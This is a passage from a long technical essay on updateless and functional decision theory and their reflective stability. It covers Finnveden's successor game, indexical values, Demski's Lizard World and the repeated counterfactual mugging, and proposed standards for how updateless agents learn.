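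The best policy is to take action 1 in both cases, which yields 1. But an agent that chooses a single action rather than a whole policy may expect itself to take action 0 in both cases, which yields 0. Changing only its response to 0 would lower the payoff to −99, and changing only its response to 1 would lower it to −100. The agent therefore keeps both responses, whereas choosing a whole policy would let it change both at once and get 1.

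Soares accepted that the footnote was wrong as written. He kept a weaker claim, that choosing policies matters only in problems that can be recast as having several agents who must coordinate before they make their observations in order to win. Slepnev thought that coordination, amnesia and prediction all gave rise to the same set of problems, and he retold the puzzle of the red and blue rooms in terms of each. Their positions ended up close, and what we call these problems hardly matters for stability. An FDT agent that follows the published rule can fail on them, so a proof that it wouldn't modify itself would need some counterpart to Policy Coordination or Action Coordination. A proof for the version that Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer, which chooses whole policies, would not need one.

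The difference in how the theories evaluate an action is harder to deal with. Soares and Fallenstein give several reasons for distrusting conditional expectations. If an agent's behaviour is fully determined and the agent knows enough about itself, it assigns probability zero to every action it won't take, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. A little uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the good one only if a cosmic ray struck its hardware. Taking the good action would therefore be evidence that the agent is damaged and should pay to be reset, which makes the good action look bad.

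Updateless agents escape some of these problems but not all. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, an agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent learns whether the scandal is real. He then sends a letter asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it pays. A UDT agent uses its prior to compare paying with refusing. If it is disposed to pay, it loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, for an average loss of $100.2 million. If it is disposed to refuse, it loses money only when there is a scandal, for an average loss of $0.6 million, so it refuses. But a UDT 1.0 agent still conditions on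 its own action, so the cosmic ray would mislead it too.

The fairness premises in the theorems rule out part of this problem. Fine-Grained Fairness requires the agent to expect the same utility from editing itself as from pretending to and then giving the forced response anyway. If only damaged agents ever edit themselves, editing is evidence of damage and pretending is not, so the premise is false. An FDT agent doesn't treat its action as evidence in this way, because its counterfactuals change the output of its decision procedure but not the causes of that output. A fairness premise stated in terms of those counterfactuals may well be easier to accept.

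With such a premise, the proof of Theorem 1 should work for the version of FDT that chooses whole policies, because it requires only that policies with the same effective behaviour have equal values, however the agent arrives at those values. Theorem 2 should likewise carry over to the published rule, with the same weakness. Theorem 3 is harder to extend. Its last step drops a condition the agent is already certain of, which probability theory always allows. An FDT agent would instead be comparing the result of setting its outputs at both *o* and *ō* with the result of setting only its output at *o*. These agree only if setting the output at *o* leaves the output at *ō* as it would have been, which depends on the agent's graph of logical dependence. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning did not yet exist, and FDT still has no general method for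 drawing the graph.

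## Later selves with different correlations or self-centred values

The theorems about updateless agents all depend on a fairness premise, which in Theorem 3 is Fine-Grained Fairness. The premise fails in worlds that punish agents for being written in C++, and excluding only such worlds would be easy to accept. But it can also fail when no one treats an agent differently because of how it thinks, since the agent's later choice may be correlated with other agents' choices when its earlier choice is not. Lukas Finnveden describes such a case in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*

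### The successor game

Alice and Bob each choose a successor. The two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice and Bob can each deploy either a "defect-bot", which never pays, or an updateless agent that decides by its creator's prior and utility function. Under both their priors, two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike.

Alice herself is an EDT agent. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind of successor, and she doesn't regard her choice of successor as evidence about what he or his successor will do.

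If Alice deploys the updateless successor, it will pay. It reasons that if it pays, Bob's successor will pay too if it is also updateless, so paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4. If it keeps its dollar, Bob's successor will keep its dollar whichever kind it is, so keeping is worth $0.

But Alice can work all this out in advance. She knows an updateless successor on Bob's side would pay, so she has a 50% chance of receiving $10 whatever she deploys. The updateless agent is therefore worth $4 to her and the defect-bot $5, so she deploys the defect-bot. She and the updateless successor have the same prior and want the same money, but they disagree because the successor's choice is evidence about Bob's side and Alice's is not.

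If Bob makes the same choice, both get nothing, while two updateless successors would have earned $9 each. Finnveden stipulates that Alice's choice is no evidence about Bob's, but it might be if Bob reasons as she does, and that could change the answer. If deploying the updateless successor raised the probability that Bob's side pays by *d*, it would cost Alice $1 and bring in $10 × *d*, so she should deploy it whenever *d* is above 0.1. With *d* at zero, Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to cooperate based on the parent's correlations, not the successor's own.

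The argument also relies on what Finnveden calls the "no prediction" assumption, that nothing Alice does gives her evidence about what Bob will observe. For any two actions *X* and *Y* that she could take, and any observation *O* that Bob could make apart from his own choice and its effects,

$$p_A(O \mid \text{Alice does } X) = p_A(O \mid \text{Alice does } Y)$$

where *p* with the subscript *A* is Alice's prior. Alice and Bob can be correlated only because they may be running similar algorithms.

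Without this assumption the result can reverse. Finnveden notes that the updateless successor would be a much better choice if the successors could see what the other side had deployed. For example, if an updateless successor pays only when it sees that its opponent is updateless, deploying one is worth 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 to Alice, and a defect-bot earns nothing because nobody will pay it.

Counterfactual mugging is also unaffected. Finnveden's argument concerns agents that resemble each other but can't observe or predict each other, whereas Omega predicts what the agent will actually do, including anything an edit forces it to do. An agent that edits itself to pay therefore does exactly as well as one that pays without an edit.

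### The same game for an updateless agent

Nobody expects EDT to be stable, so the case of Alice and Bob doesn't yet count against UDT. But before there were any tiling theorems for UDT, Finnveden said in a forum exchange with Abram Demski that the argument seemed to generalize and that the conjecture that UDT tiles was probably false. An updateless agent makes a different decision at time 1 from the one it made at time 0, and according to its prior, the later decision may be correlated with facts that the earlier one is not. From the point of view of the agent at time 0, letting the later self act on those correlations is bad.

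To test this, suppose Alice is a single UDT 1.0 agent. At time 0 she can wait, or she can edit herself so that she will keep her dollar at time 1. At time 1 she and Bob each decide whether to pay $1 to send the other $10. Her prior gives a 50% chance that Bob will do whatever her decision procedure recommends at time 1, because he runs a similar one, and a 50% chance that he will keep his dollar regardless. Her choice at time 0 is no evidence about Bob. She uses the same prior throughout and learns nothing relevant between the two times.

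At time 1, paying is worth $4 and keeping the dollar is worth $0, so without an edit she will pay. She knows this at time 0, so she values waiting at $4. If she edits herself, she will keep her dollar, but the edit doesn't change what an updateless procedure recommends in that situation. Bob will therefore still pay if he is running one, so editing is worth $5 and she strictly prefers it to waiting.

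So the argument does extend to UDT 1.0 if an agent can have correlations like these. The premise of Theorem 3 that fails is Fine-Grained Fairness, which requires editing to be worth the same as pretending to edit and then keeping the dollar anyway. But if Alice's procedure recommends keeping the dollar, Bob's does too, so pretending is worth $0 and editing is worth $5. The other premises can all hold: the edit forces only one response; paying is the best response both by itself and as part of the best plan; and Alice knows how she will decide and what the decision is worth.

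A difference in correlations doesn't always give Alice a reason to edit herself. Let *d*₀ be the amount by which editing at time 0 lowers the probability that Bob pays, and *d*₁ the amount by which keeping the dollar at time 1 lowers it. Alice will pay at time 1 if *d*₁ is above 0.1, but at time 0 she wants her later self to pay only if *d*₀ is above 0.1. If the values are 0.3 and 0.5, both conditions hold and she has no reason to edit herself. If *d*₀ is above 0.1 and *d*₁ is below it, she wants to force her later self to pay. She also has no reason to edit herself if she values Bob's money as much as her own, because paying then turns $1 into $10 whatever he does.

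UDT 1.1 is harder to destabilize because it chooses the responses for both times in one maximization. Suppose Bob might be another UDT 1.1 agent who has the same chance to edit himself and would choose the same policy as Alice. If she chooses "edit, pay", meaning that she edits herself and her own rule for time 1 is to pay, then Bob edits himself too and nobody pays. This policy is worth $0, while "wait, pay" is worth $4.

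But suppose Bob has no chance to edit himself, and his choice matches whatever Alice's policy prescribes for time 1, even if an edit has overwritten that instruction. Then "edit, pay" is worth $5, while "pretend, keep" produces the same behaviour but is worth $0. Policy Fairness therefore fails, and a UDT 1.1 agent also prefers the edit. This version is less believable because Bob's choice has to depend on a part of Alice's policy that never takes effect.

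### Whether editing oneself has the same correlations as acting

Demski replied that every tiling argument depends on assumptions, so the questions are when a theory tiles and how unfortunate the necessary assumptions are. He thought that ruling out Finnveden's case would require assuming that a later act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He called this a big assumption, but also the sort he would expect to need. He connected it with Yudkowsky's idea that the environment should respond only to an agent's policy and not to its "rituals of cognition", since he saw editing oneself early and deciding late as differing only in ritual.

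Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably defeat his counterexample, but he didn't want to rely on it in practice. In his example, a human decides whether to program an AI to take some action. A thousand years later, the AI has become a superintelligence running on a Jupiter-sized computer, and it considers the same action itself. Finnveden expected the human's decision to correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences.

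Tiling theorems are partly meant for cases like this. Demski and colleagues list a human's trust in an AI system among the intended applications, and they think this application may matter even more than an AI system's trust in its own later stages.

The comparison with rituals of cognition seems weaker than Demski suggests. In the usual unfair cases, the environment detects how an agent works and treats it accordingly. In the successor game, the "no prediction" assumption guarantees that nobody detects anything about Alice. Bob's choice is related to hers only because he may be running a similar procedure. A ban on spiteful environments is therefore not enough to exclude the game. Excluding it also requires defending a claim about which agents' decisions resemble each other. Finnveden said he would be very interested to see someone argue that this claim is typically true.

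One possible defence comes up in the discussion under Wei Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). Dai describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few CDT agents, who meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can tell which agents are which, and the CDT agents do better.

With Alice and Bob's payoffs, we can shrink the population to two updateless agents and one CDT agent. Each updateless agent pays and expects $4, because its partner is the other updateless agent half the time. The CDT agent keeps its dollar and always receives $10. If one updateless agent secretly turned itself into a CDT agent while the other stayed the same, it would expect $5. Alice compares the same two amounts, $4 and $5, at time 0.

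One participant in the discussion argued that an updateless agent wouldn't make this change. It would reason that changing its own code logically implies that other updateless agents change theirs the same way, leaving them all with nothing. If so, the edit has the same correlations as the act, and Alice shouldn't edit herself either.

Another participant replied that cooperation based on similarity is probably fragile, since small differences in source code could destroy it. Cooperation between agents who can read each other's code doesn't depend on similarity in this way. The first participant could only say that people generally hope the correlation survives such differences. If it doesn't, the claim that updateless agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would be false or of little practical use, since such agents are unlikely to all have identical code.

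Even if the correlation is robust, this defence works only when the other agents have a similar chance to edit themselves. It might help in Finnveden's example of the human programmer if programmers on other planets face the same decision about their own AIs, but it doesn't help if Bob has nothing to edit.

Other work on tiling doesn't avoid the problem. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* assumes a similar kind of fairness, roughly that learning that one takes a particular action shouldn't lower one's estimate of the value of a given sequence of actions. It notes that some such condition seems necessary, because without one an agent can have an incentive to change how it selects its actions.

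*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes other premises of Theorem 3 but keeps Fine-Grained Fairness. It allows the agent's estimates of the two options to differ for a time, on the grounds that their true values are equal and experience will bring the estimates together. In Alice's case the true values differ, so experience would only make her more confident that editing is worth $5 and pretending is worth nothing.

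Demski was willing to accept some failures of this kind. He regards tiling theorems as sanity checks, which show that a decision theory behaves well in easier cases. Outside those cases, he would count it as a success if UDT failed to tile but still chose its successor reasonably. Alice arguably meets this standard, since by her own prior the edit gains her a dollar. But an agent can have good reasons for replacing its decision theory and still be reflectively unstable, so accepting this answer means giving up the claim that an updateless agent would never want to change.

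Demski also asked whether dropping the assumption about correlations would yield a useful generalization of UDT. At time 0, Alice wants a later self that values each act at what it would have been worth for her to force that act at time 0. Finnveden similarly describes an EDT agent's successor as trying to benefit agents that its parent was correlated with and looking for further evidence about who they were.

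One-way influence complicates this. If Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's but his is not evidence about hers, she gains nothing by helping Bob in particular. She gains by helping agents who see their own choices as evidence about hers, because she wants Bob to help agents who see their choices as evidence about his, and she is one of them. Her successor therefore has to find out who could have influenced her in this way, without treating her actual choice as evidence. Once that choice is taken as fixed, nobody could have influenced it.

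Finnveden isn't sure what algorithm would do all this. Such a theory would also need a rule for which moment counts as time 0, since an agent whose correlations change would preserve different ones depending on when it started. Demski thought it quite plausible that UDT needs to be generalized, but he expected even his generalization to need an assumption that rules out Finnveden's counterexample.

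### Values that refer to whoever holds them

Alice and Bob come into conflict only because they want different things. An agent can come into conflict with its own copies for the same reason if its values are *indexical*. Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Wanting money for myself, here, is an indexical value, and two copies of an agent with this desire want money to go to different places.

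The list of open problems in Dai's 2023 post begins with the claim that "Indexical values are not reflectively consistent." He had given an example years earlier in the comments on his post *Where do selfish values come from?* In it, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the 2 units. If it thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, it expects 1 unit from that choice and half a unit from the other. But the copy that chooses gets nothing if it picks the 2 units and 1 unit if it doesn't, so it takes the 1 unit. An egoist that foresees this wants to turn itself into a different kind of agent before it is copied.

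One commenter suggested that a selfish value could simply point to whoever holds it. He compared this to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where to find some data on its disk. The same number may refer to different data on another computer. Similarly, when an agent is copied, each copy inherits the desire for pleasure "for me", but "me" refers to a different individual in each.

In his 2023 post, Dai says that UDT "solves" this problem (his quotation marks) through the type signature of its utility function, meaning the kinds of input and output the function has. The function takes a complete history of the world and returns a number. It has no second input indicating which person in that history is the agent, so it can't represent "pleasure for me" unless a description of a particular individual replaces "me". Dai objects that humans do seem to have indexical values, and that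 UDT provides no guidance on what to do about them.

UDT doesn't require an agent to value all its copies equally. Suppose the utility function weights the choosing copy's pleasure by 3 and the other copy's by 1. Taking 1 unit of pleasure is then worth 3, and giving the other copy 2 units is worth 2. The agent prefers to take the 1 unit both before and after the copying, so it has no reason to change itself. Its values only need to stay the same whatever it learns about which copy it is.

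Keeping the prior fixed is also not enough if the agent's values change. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a variant of UDT that begins by caring about everyone, but after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. In counterfactual mugging with the $10 and $100 payments, this agent still gives each result of the coin flip a probability of 0.5 after it has seen heads. But it no longer cares about the version of itself that saw tails, so it counts the $100 as worthless. It values paying at 0.5 × −$10 = −$5 and refuses, although before the flip it would have wanted to commit to paying.

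The same post describes two other ways to design a selfish agent. One makes the agent's utility depend on its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its future observations and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. He says such an agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and so isn't reflectively consistent.

The other option is to give a UDT agent a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. This agent is selfish and doesn't have the same problem, but Dai doesn't think humans start out this way, since nobody is born with such a description in their brain. He suggests that people may have begun with one of the unstable designs and later changed themselves into agents with fixed selfish values.

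A participant in the 2023 discussion proposed another solution, that every copy should favour the original. In Dai's example, the chooser would take the 1 unit if it was the original and give the original the 2 units if it was the duplicate. The agent would approve of both choices before it was copied. Someone else doubted that it is always clear which copy is the original.

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a separate theory of rational agents, compared conflicts between copies to the conflicts a person has with their future self when they discount the future inconsistently. She accepts that human psychology may contain such conflicts, but thinks rational agents should resolve them by negotiating internally until they have a single coherent set of values. She also thinks it always makes sense for an agent to commit in advance to caring about its copies. If she is right, indexical values are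 no objection to UDT, because an agent would settle its values first and could then follow UDT without wanting to change.

It is less clear which values the agent should settle on. Dai says that an AI whose values narrow with each observation would freeze its current values, because this is the best way to satisfy them. A human might decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and return to earlier ones. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai also considers keeping the unstable decision theory, perhaps because people value having one that isn't too alien to them. He doesn't choose between these options.

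In the copying case, the result depends on when values are frozen. If the egoist freezes its concern for both future copies before it is copied, the chooser will give the 2 units to the other copy. If each copy freezes its own selfish values afterward, the chooser will take the 1 unit and not want to change, even though the original agent wanted it to give the other copy the 2 units.

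## Starting beliefs that keep an updateless agent from learning

An agent with settled values still needs a prior, and an updateless agent always uses the same one. It can learn if that prior favours a policy that responds to evidence. In Dai's urn example, the best policy according to the prior used the evidence from every draw. But a prior that covers many possible worlds may not favour such a policy.

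### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

Demski and colleagues explore this with a variation on counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin is biased and the agent's prior treats every degree of bias as equally likely. Before the flip that counts, Omega shows the agent several demonstration flips of the coin. The stakes are still $10 on heads and $100 on tails, but the agent's answer may now depend on the demonstration, so "would have paid" can mean two different things.

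In the first version, Omega considers what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw. If the agent estimates the probability of heads at *h* after the demonstration, paying is better when $100 × (1 − *h*) is more than $10 × *h*, that is, when *h* is below 10/11. If all *n* demonstration flips land heads, the estimate is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The agent therefore pays after eight heads in a row, is indifferent after nine and refuses after ten. It treats the demonstration as an updateful agent would, and is updateless only about the final flip.

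In the second version, Omega pays the $100 on tails with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying when asked, averaged over everything the demonstration might have shown instead of based only on what it did show. The agent now pays even if the demonstration shows a hundred heads in a row.

To see why, take any one demonstration and let *c* be the prior probability that it occurs and the final flip then lands heads. Being willing to pay after this demonstration costs $10 × *c* on average. Heads has a prior probability of one half, so this demonstration occurs in a fraction 2*c* of the cases in which Omega asks for money. Being willing to pay in those cases raises the chance of receiving $100 on tails by 2*c*. Tails also has a prior probability of one half, so the average gain is 0.5 × 2*c* × $100, or $100 × *c*. The gain is ten times the cost whatever the demonstration showed, as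 with a fair coin.

For the general rule, let φ be the supposition that the agent responds to observation *o*₁ in a certain way, and divide the agent's expected utility among everything it might observe:

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \varphi) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \varphi)\; \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \varphi, o)$$

If φ barely affects the probabilities of the observations, or the expected utility in any branch except *o*₁, the agent can ignore the other terms. It then picks the response that is best given *o*₁, as an updateful agent would. In the first version of the mugging, what the agent does after ten heads doesn't affect its payoff after any other demonstration, but in the second version it does.

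An updateless agent departs from updateful behaviour only when its prior gives it a reason to. The reason can come from any world in the prior, including worlds the agent has already learned it is not in.

### Lizard World

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that the usual claims about UDT rest on an unstated assumption. People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging normally give the agent a prior that matches the problem: Omega exists, it is honest, and the coin is fair. They don't say how the agent came to have this prior. A more realistic agent has existed for a while, has learned a good deal about the world, and has enough evidence to be confident that it faces the problem described. For UDT to give the textbook answer, nothing else in the agent's prior can bear on what it should do there.

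Demski doubts that this last condition usually holds. Suppose the agent's prior gave a 50% chance to ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They greatly reward any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory, ignoring what the theory would recommend about the reward itself. An agent can earn the reward by being one that would refuse a counterfactual mugging on Earth.

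Let *w* be the prior probability of Lizard World and *R* the lizards' reward, and suppose that on Earth the agent will face the mugging with $10 and $100. Paying is worth $45 × (1 − *w*), while refusing is worth *R* × *w*. With *w* at one half, the agent refuses whenever the reward is more than $45. With *w* at one in a million, the reward has to be more than about $45 million, but the lizards are imaginary, so their reward can be set that high.

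Even after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, an updateless agent still uses the original value of *w*, whereas an updateful agent would have dismissed Lizard World long ago. The lizards' offer is a kind of counterfactual mugging, since the agent gives something up in one branch to gain more in another. By accepting it, UDT makes the same kind of trade that its supporters praise it for making with Omega.

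A narrow prior that contains only Earth would avoid this, but an agent can only learn that it is in a certain world if its prior gave that world some probability. Theorists therefore usually start an agent with a very broad prior. Demski's example is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs. A prior like this gives some weight to many peculiar worlds.

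### A mugging that never stops

Demski's other example is a counterfactual mugging with Nesov's stakes, $100 against $10,000. The agent loses the coin flip and pays. A week later Omega returns with the same request, based on the same flip, and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid $100.

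Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, that each dollar is worth as much to it as the last, and that it discounts later weeks enough to keep the totals finite. Under the original prior, each payment then has an expected value of $4,950, so a UDT agent pays every week. Paying in only some weeks is worth more than never paying but less than always paying. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 to benefit a branch that it has known all along to be unreal.

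Several commenters on the post were not troubled by this. Dai thought UDT's behaviour in the repeated mugging was fine. Another commenter compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Finnveden asked why repetition should matter more than higher stakes, given that the agent learns nothing relevant from one week to the next. Someone else pointed out that the loser of an ordinary bet is in a similar position if nobody can enforce payment.

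Demski later agreed that the repeated mugging convinces only people who already share his intuition, and that Lizard World is a better example. If an agent should agree to one of the mugger's requests, it is hard to see why it should refuse the hundredth. The repeated mugging is more useful as a test of what it would mean for an updateless agent to learn.

### Two standards for learning

Demski proposes two such standards. Let *P*₀ be the agent's prior, and let *Pₙ* be what *P*₀ would become if the agent updated on its observations up to time *n*.

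The first standard is *Learning-UDT*. An agent satisfies it if, for every *n*, there is some time after which all its decisions maximize expected utility according to *Pₙ*. The agent must therefore eventually act as UDT recommends under its original prior, *P*₀, and under each updated prior. That is possible only if UDT eventually recommends the same actions under the original prior as under each updated one.

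In the repeated mugging, an agent should pay every week according to *P*₀, but never according to any prior that already includes the result of the flip. There is therefore no time after which its decisions can satisfy both priors. Because of this, learning-UDT restricts which priors an updateless agent can have and which problems it can face.

The second standard, *Eventual Learning*, changes the decision rule instead. At each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the prior

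$$P_{f(t)}, \qquad \text{where } f(t) \text{ increases without bound}$$

The agent is updateless about recent observations but updates on each one once it is old enough. For example, let *f*(*t*) be *t*/10 rounded down, with *t* in weeks, and suppose the agent learns the result of Omega's coin in week 1. In weeks 1 to 9 it still uses *P*₀, so it pays $100 each week. From week 10 it uses a prior that includes the result. The lucky branch now has probability zero, so paying would gain nothing, and the agent stops after losing $900 in total. It would also stop caring about lizards once its working prior included the observation that it was on Earth.

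The same agent would keep paying if Omega flipped a new coin every week. In week 50 its working prior includes only what it had observed by week 5, so the agent still assigns a 50% chance to each side of week 50's coin. Demski wants an agent to behave this way, learning to pay when the coins are independent without paying forever for a single flip. The definition doesn't guarantee this behavior, because it also allows *f*(*t*) = *t*, which makes the agent completely updateful. The delay has to be long enough that the agent decides before it updates on the coin.

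Eventual Learning makes an agent reflectively unstable. In week 5 our agent still judges by *P*₀ and can foresee that it will refuse to pay from week 10 on. By *P*₀, each refusal gives up $4,950 on average. If the agent can edit its own code in week 5, it will make itself pay forever, which removes the learning rule before it has any effect. Demski has an imaginary opponent raise this objection, saying that any agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

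One could also keep UDT as it is and choose a prior in which no branch depends on another forever. The imaginary opponent asks why the real world should fit this limit, since if it doesn't, the agent is being told to believe something false. Demski concedes, at least for now, that repeated muggings and Lizard Worlds are possible. He compares the limit to a common assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this of the real world, but without the assumption an agent may never risk exploring. He also suspects that the limit might arise naturally for an agent with finite computing power, which can only believe in finitely many dependencies between branches at a time.

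### Paying only some of the time

A commenter argued that an agent must either update on a fact and give up the strategic benefits of not updating on it, or never update and stay stuck with its prior. Demski replied that an agent facing many muggings could pay in some and refuse in others, and so get some of both benefits. The commenter answered that the agent still has to either pay or refuse in each one.

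Demski has a rough idea of how an agent might decide when to stop. Scott Garrabrant and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor had both suggested treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a bargain. In Demski's toy example, Omega comes five times and the agent starts with $500. The two branches agree on the number of payments that maximizes the product of their final wealth. This is Nash's bargaining rule, assuming both would end up with nothing if they failed to agree.

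| Payments | Wealth in the lucky branch | Wealth in the unlucky branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. Demski calls the idea hand-wavy and notes that the unlucky branch gains nothing from this deal, so the deal would have to be part of some larger bargain. It is unclear how much the bargaining contributes, because an ordinary updateless agent would also pay exactly twice if it considered the coin fair and its utility were the logarithm of its final wealth. Maximizing the average logarithm is the same as maximizing the product. The example may only show that an agent for which money has diminishing value should limit what it pays.

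Demski hopes that a worked-out version would also justify mostly ignoring Lizard World. A fair bargain might give little weight to a hypothesis if satisfying it would constrain what the agent does in every other world.

### Nosy neighbours

The same difficulty can arise when an agent is unsure about its own values. A commenter on Demski's post doubted that there was a problem. He imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, with a long computation that reveals which is which. A UDT agent does the computation and opens the one with $100 if it has enough time, and otherwise opens neither. Ordinary UDT handles this without a special rule for updating.

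Demski replied with an example about an AI that has to learn what to value. It starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that only puppies matter and a 50% chance that only rainbows do. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, while filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if puppies matter, because they are harder to make. Making the wrong one is worth nothing. The AI will observe which one matters before it makes anything.

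With ordinary values, a UDT agent learns from its observation, even though rainbows have the higher value by its prior. Always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, while using the observation to make whatever matters in the agent's world is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, so the agent chooses the second policy.

Now suppose that each hypothesis also concerns what happens in the other world. If rainbows matter, they matter just as much in the world where puppies do, and the reverse. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". The values of the four policies become:

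| Policy | Ordinary values | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what matters in each world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, which beats matching the world. The AI therefore keeps making rainbows even if it observes that puppies are what matters.

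The result depends on how nosy the hypotheses are. If the other world's weight under each hypothesis is a fraction *k* of its own world's weight, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50*k*. Matching is still worth 95, because it never puts rainbows in the puppy world or puppies in the rainbow world. The AI therefore stops learning only if *k* is above 0.9. This threshold is lower when the values of rainbows and puppies are further apart. If puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, any *k* above 0.1 would be enough.

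The commenter found it hard to make sense of a hypothesis like "I value paperclips, even in the world where I value staples". Demski offered one interpretation, in which a utility function might assign value to mathematical facts, such as how many puppies appear in a certain computation. Some computations that people in one world could study accurately model the other world, so a utility function over computations also covers what happens there. Lizard World is the equivalent for beliefs, since what happens there depends on what the agent would do elsewhere.

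Demski added that his argument holds even if nosy neighbours don't make sense. A broad prior contains plenty of nonsense, which he thinks is hard to rule out without learning. Someone who thought nosy neighbours always made sense might see this as just another counterfactual mugging that the agent is right to accept, and so not a problem for UDT.

### Whether a sensible prior avoids the problem

Dai questioned whether any of this is special to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. That person would never eat an apple. Dai thought a reasonable prior would assign a low probability to both such gods and Lizard World from the start. He saw the remaining problem, working out what a reasonable prior is, as one for philosophy rather than a problem with learning.

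Demski agreed that updateful agents face strange hypotheses too, but he thought they could handle them better. They can lower the probability of a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it. With a prior that favours simple hypotheses, they will tend either to interpret the evidence sensibly or to give gods and heavens a low probability for being complicated. People can also correct an updateful agent directly by giving feedback on its value estimates. None of this helps much with Lizard World. An updateless agent uses only the hypothesis's prior weight, which neither evidence nor feedback reduces. Favouring simplicity may not exclude the hypothesis either, because the lizards might reward behaviour in many worlds, in which case it doesn't need a long description that singles out Earth.

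Dai's god is a problem for both updateful and updateless agents. The god never intervenes, so nothing a person sees on Earth counts against it, and updating doesn't help. An agent in Lizard World would presumably see lizards, so an updateful agent on Earth can rule out that world almost immediately, while an updateless agent keeps giving it weight in its decisions. Both kinds of agent need a prior that gives little weight to hypotheses they could never test, but an updateless agent's prior must also give little weight to hypotheses it will soon refute.

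Another objection is that strange worlds might cancel out, because for each world that rewards refusing Omega, there might be another that punishes refusal. UDT's behaviour would then change only if the prior favoured one kind over the other. The same reasoning applies to muggers. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* says that an agent with a broad prior pays Omega because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers such as No-mega.

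Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. Unless someone designed the prior with this problem in mind, he expected that other possible worlds would often influence the agent more than what it knew about its own. His view is more plausible if the rewards can be very large. Suppose one group of lizards offers $1 billion for refusing to pay Omega and another offers $1 billion for paying. The $45 from the mugging decides the matter only if the prior probabilities of the two groups differ by no more than about 45 in a billion. If there were a limit on how much utility any world could offer, the probabilities could differ by more.

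Another commenter expected limited computing power to solve most of the problem. An agent does better to think about worlds that are likelier and easier to analyze than Lizard World, and lizards with similar limits would have little reason to think about Earth. Strange worlds would then not affect the agent because it wouldn't consider them, but its prior might still handle them badly.

### What this means for stability

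An updateless agent with a poor prior can be stable. Suppose a UDT 1.1 agent gives Lizard World one chance in a million and expects to receive $1 billion there if it would refuse Omega on Earth. Under its prior, refusing has an expected value of $1,000 and paying has one of about $45. The lizards respond only to what the agent would do, so if nothing else in the prior is unfair, Policy Fairness holds and the theorem for UDT 1.1 applies. The agent therefore has no reason to modify itself, and on Earth it keeps refusing Omega even though it knows it will never receive the lizards' reward.

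Demski and his imaginary opponent disagree about whether this counts as acting badly. The opponent says that UDT departs from the best action in the agent's actual branch only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a "prior reason" is not the same as a "good reason". When people write down a decision problem, they assume that the prior describes the situation correctly, but nothing guarantees this for the prior an agent starts with. The tiling theorems can't settle the disagreement because they rely on that same prior.

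A broad prior can also make the agent unstable. It might include a world where other lizards give $1 billion to any agent that has rewritten itself to follow CDT, regardless of what it does afterwards. If the agent gives this world a one-in-a-million chance, the rewrite has an expected value of $1,000, while an agent that behaved the same way without the rewrite would get nothing from the lizards. Policy Fairness then fails even if Earth is fair, as it did for the agent that believed the world rewards code written in Python. Unless some other strange world offsets the reward, the agent abandons UDT even though the lizards don't exist. A prior that covers every computable world will include worlds like this, so the broad prior an agent needs for learning makes the theorem's main premise harder to satisfy.

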